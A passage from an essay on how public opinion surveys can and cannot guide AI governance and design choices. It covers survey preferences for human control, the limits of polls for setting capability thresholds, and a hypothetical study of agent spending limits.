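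Fairness is another argument for using opinion data. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, and need not discover the true moral theory first. On this view, people can accept a rule they dislike if a fair process produced it. But the process is hardly fair to someone who pictures a robot when she votes if her vote is then used to change a chatbot, so the argument works better for general principles than for detailed rules.

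### Decisions that vague answers can support

Answers to general questions about AI can support a choice of direction. Roser's comparison of five American surveys found that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones however pollsters ask, so a government promoting AI without new safeguards could not claim public support. General answers can also support a choice of priorities. Americans rate human control about 30 points above innovation as a government goal, and only a very large misunderstanding could reverse that gap.

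Opinion surveys can't determine thresholds, such as how capable a model may become before outsiders have to test it, or how long a pause should last. In polls on superintelligence, many people say they want proof of safety first, but they have not said what would count as proof. General answers can't provide behavioural rules either. Swiss respondents' acceptance of AI varied with the decision it would make, even though they had all read the same definition, so one average for "AI" would be a poor guide to any of those decisions.

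A company deciding when its agent should ask permission could begin with the general preference for human control, and then ask people about that agent. It could randomly assign them to versions that can spend up to $5, $50 or $500 without asking, and let them choose a different limit after a few weeks of use. The company could use their answers to set the limit, but would learn little from them about warehouse robots.
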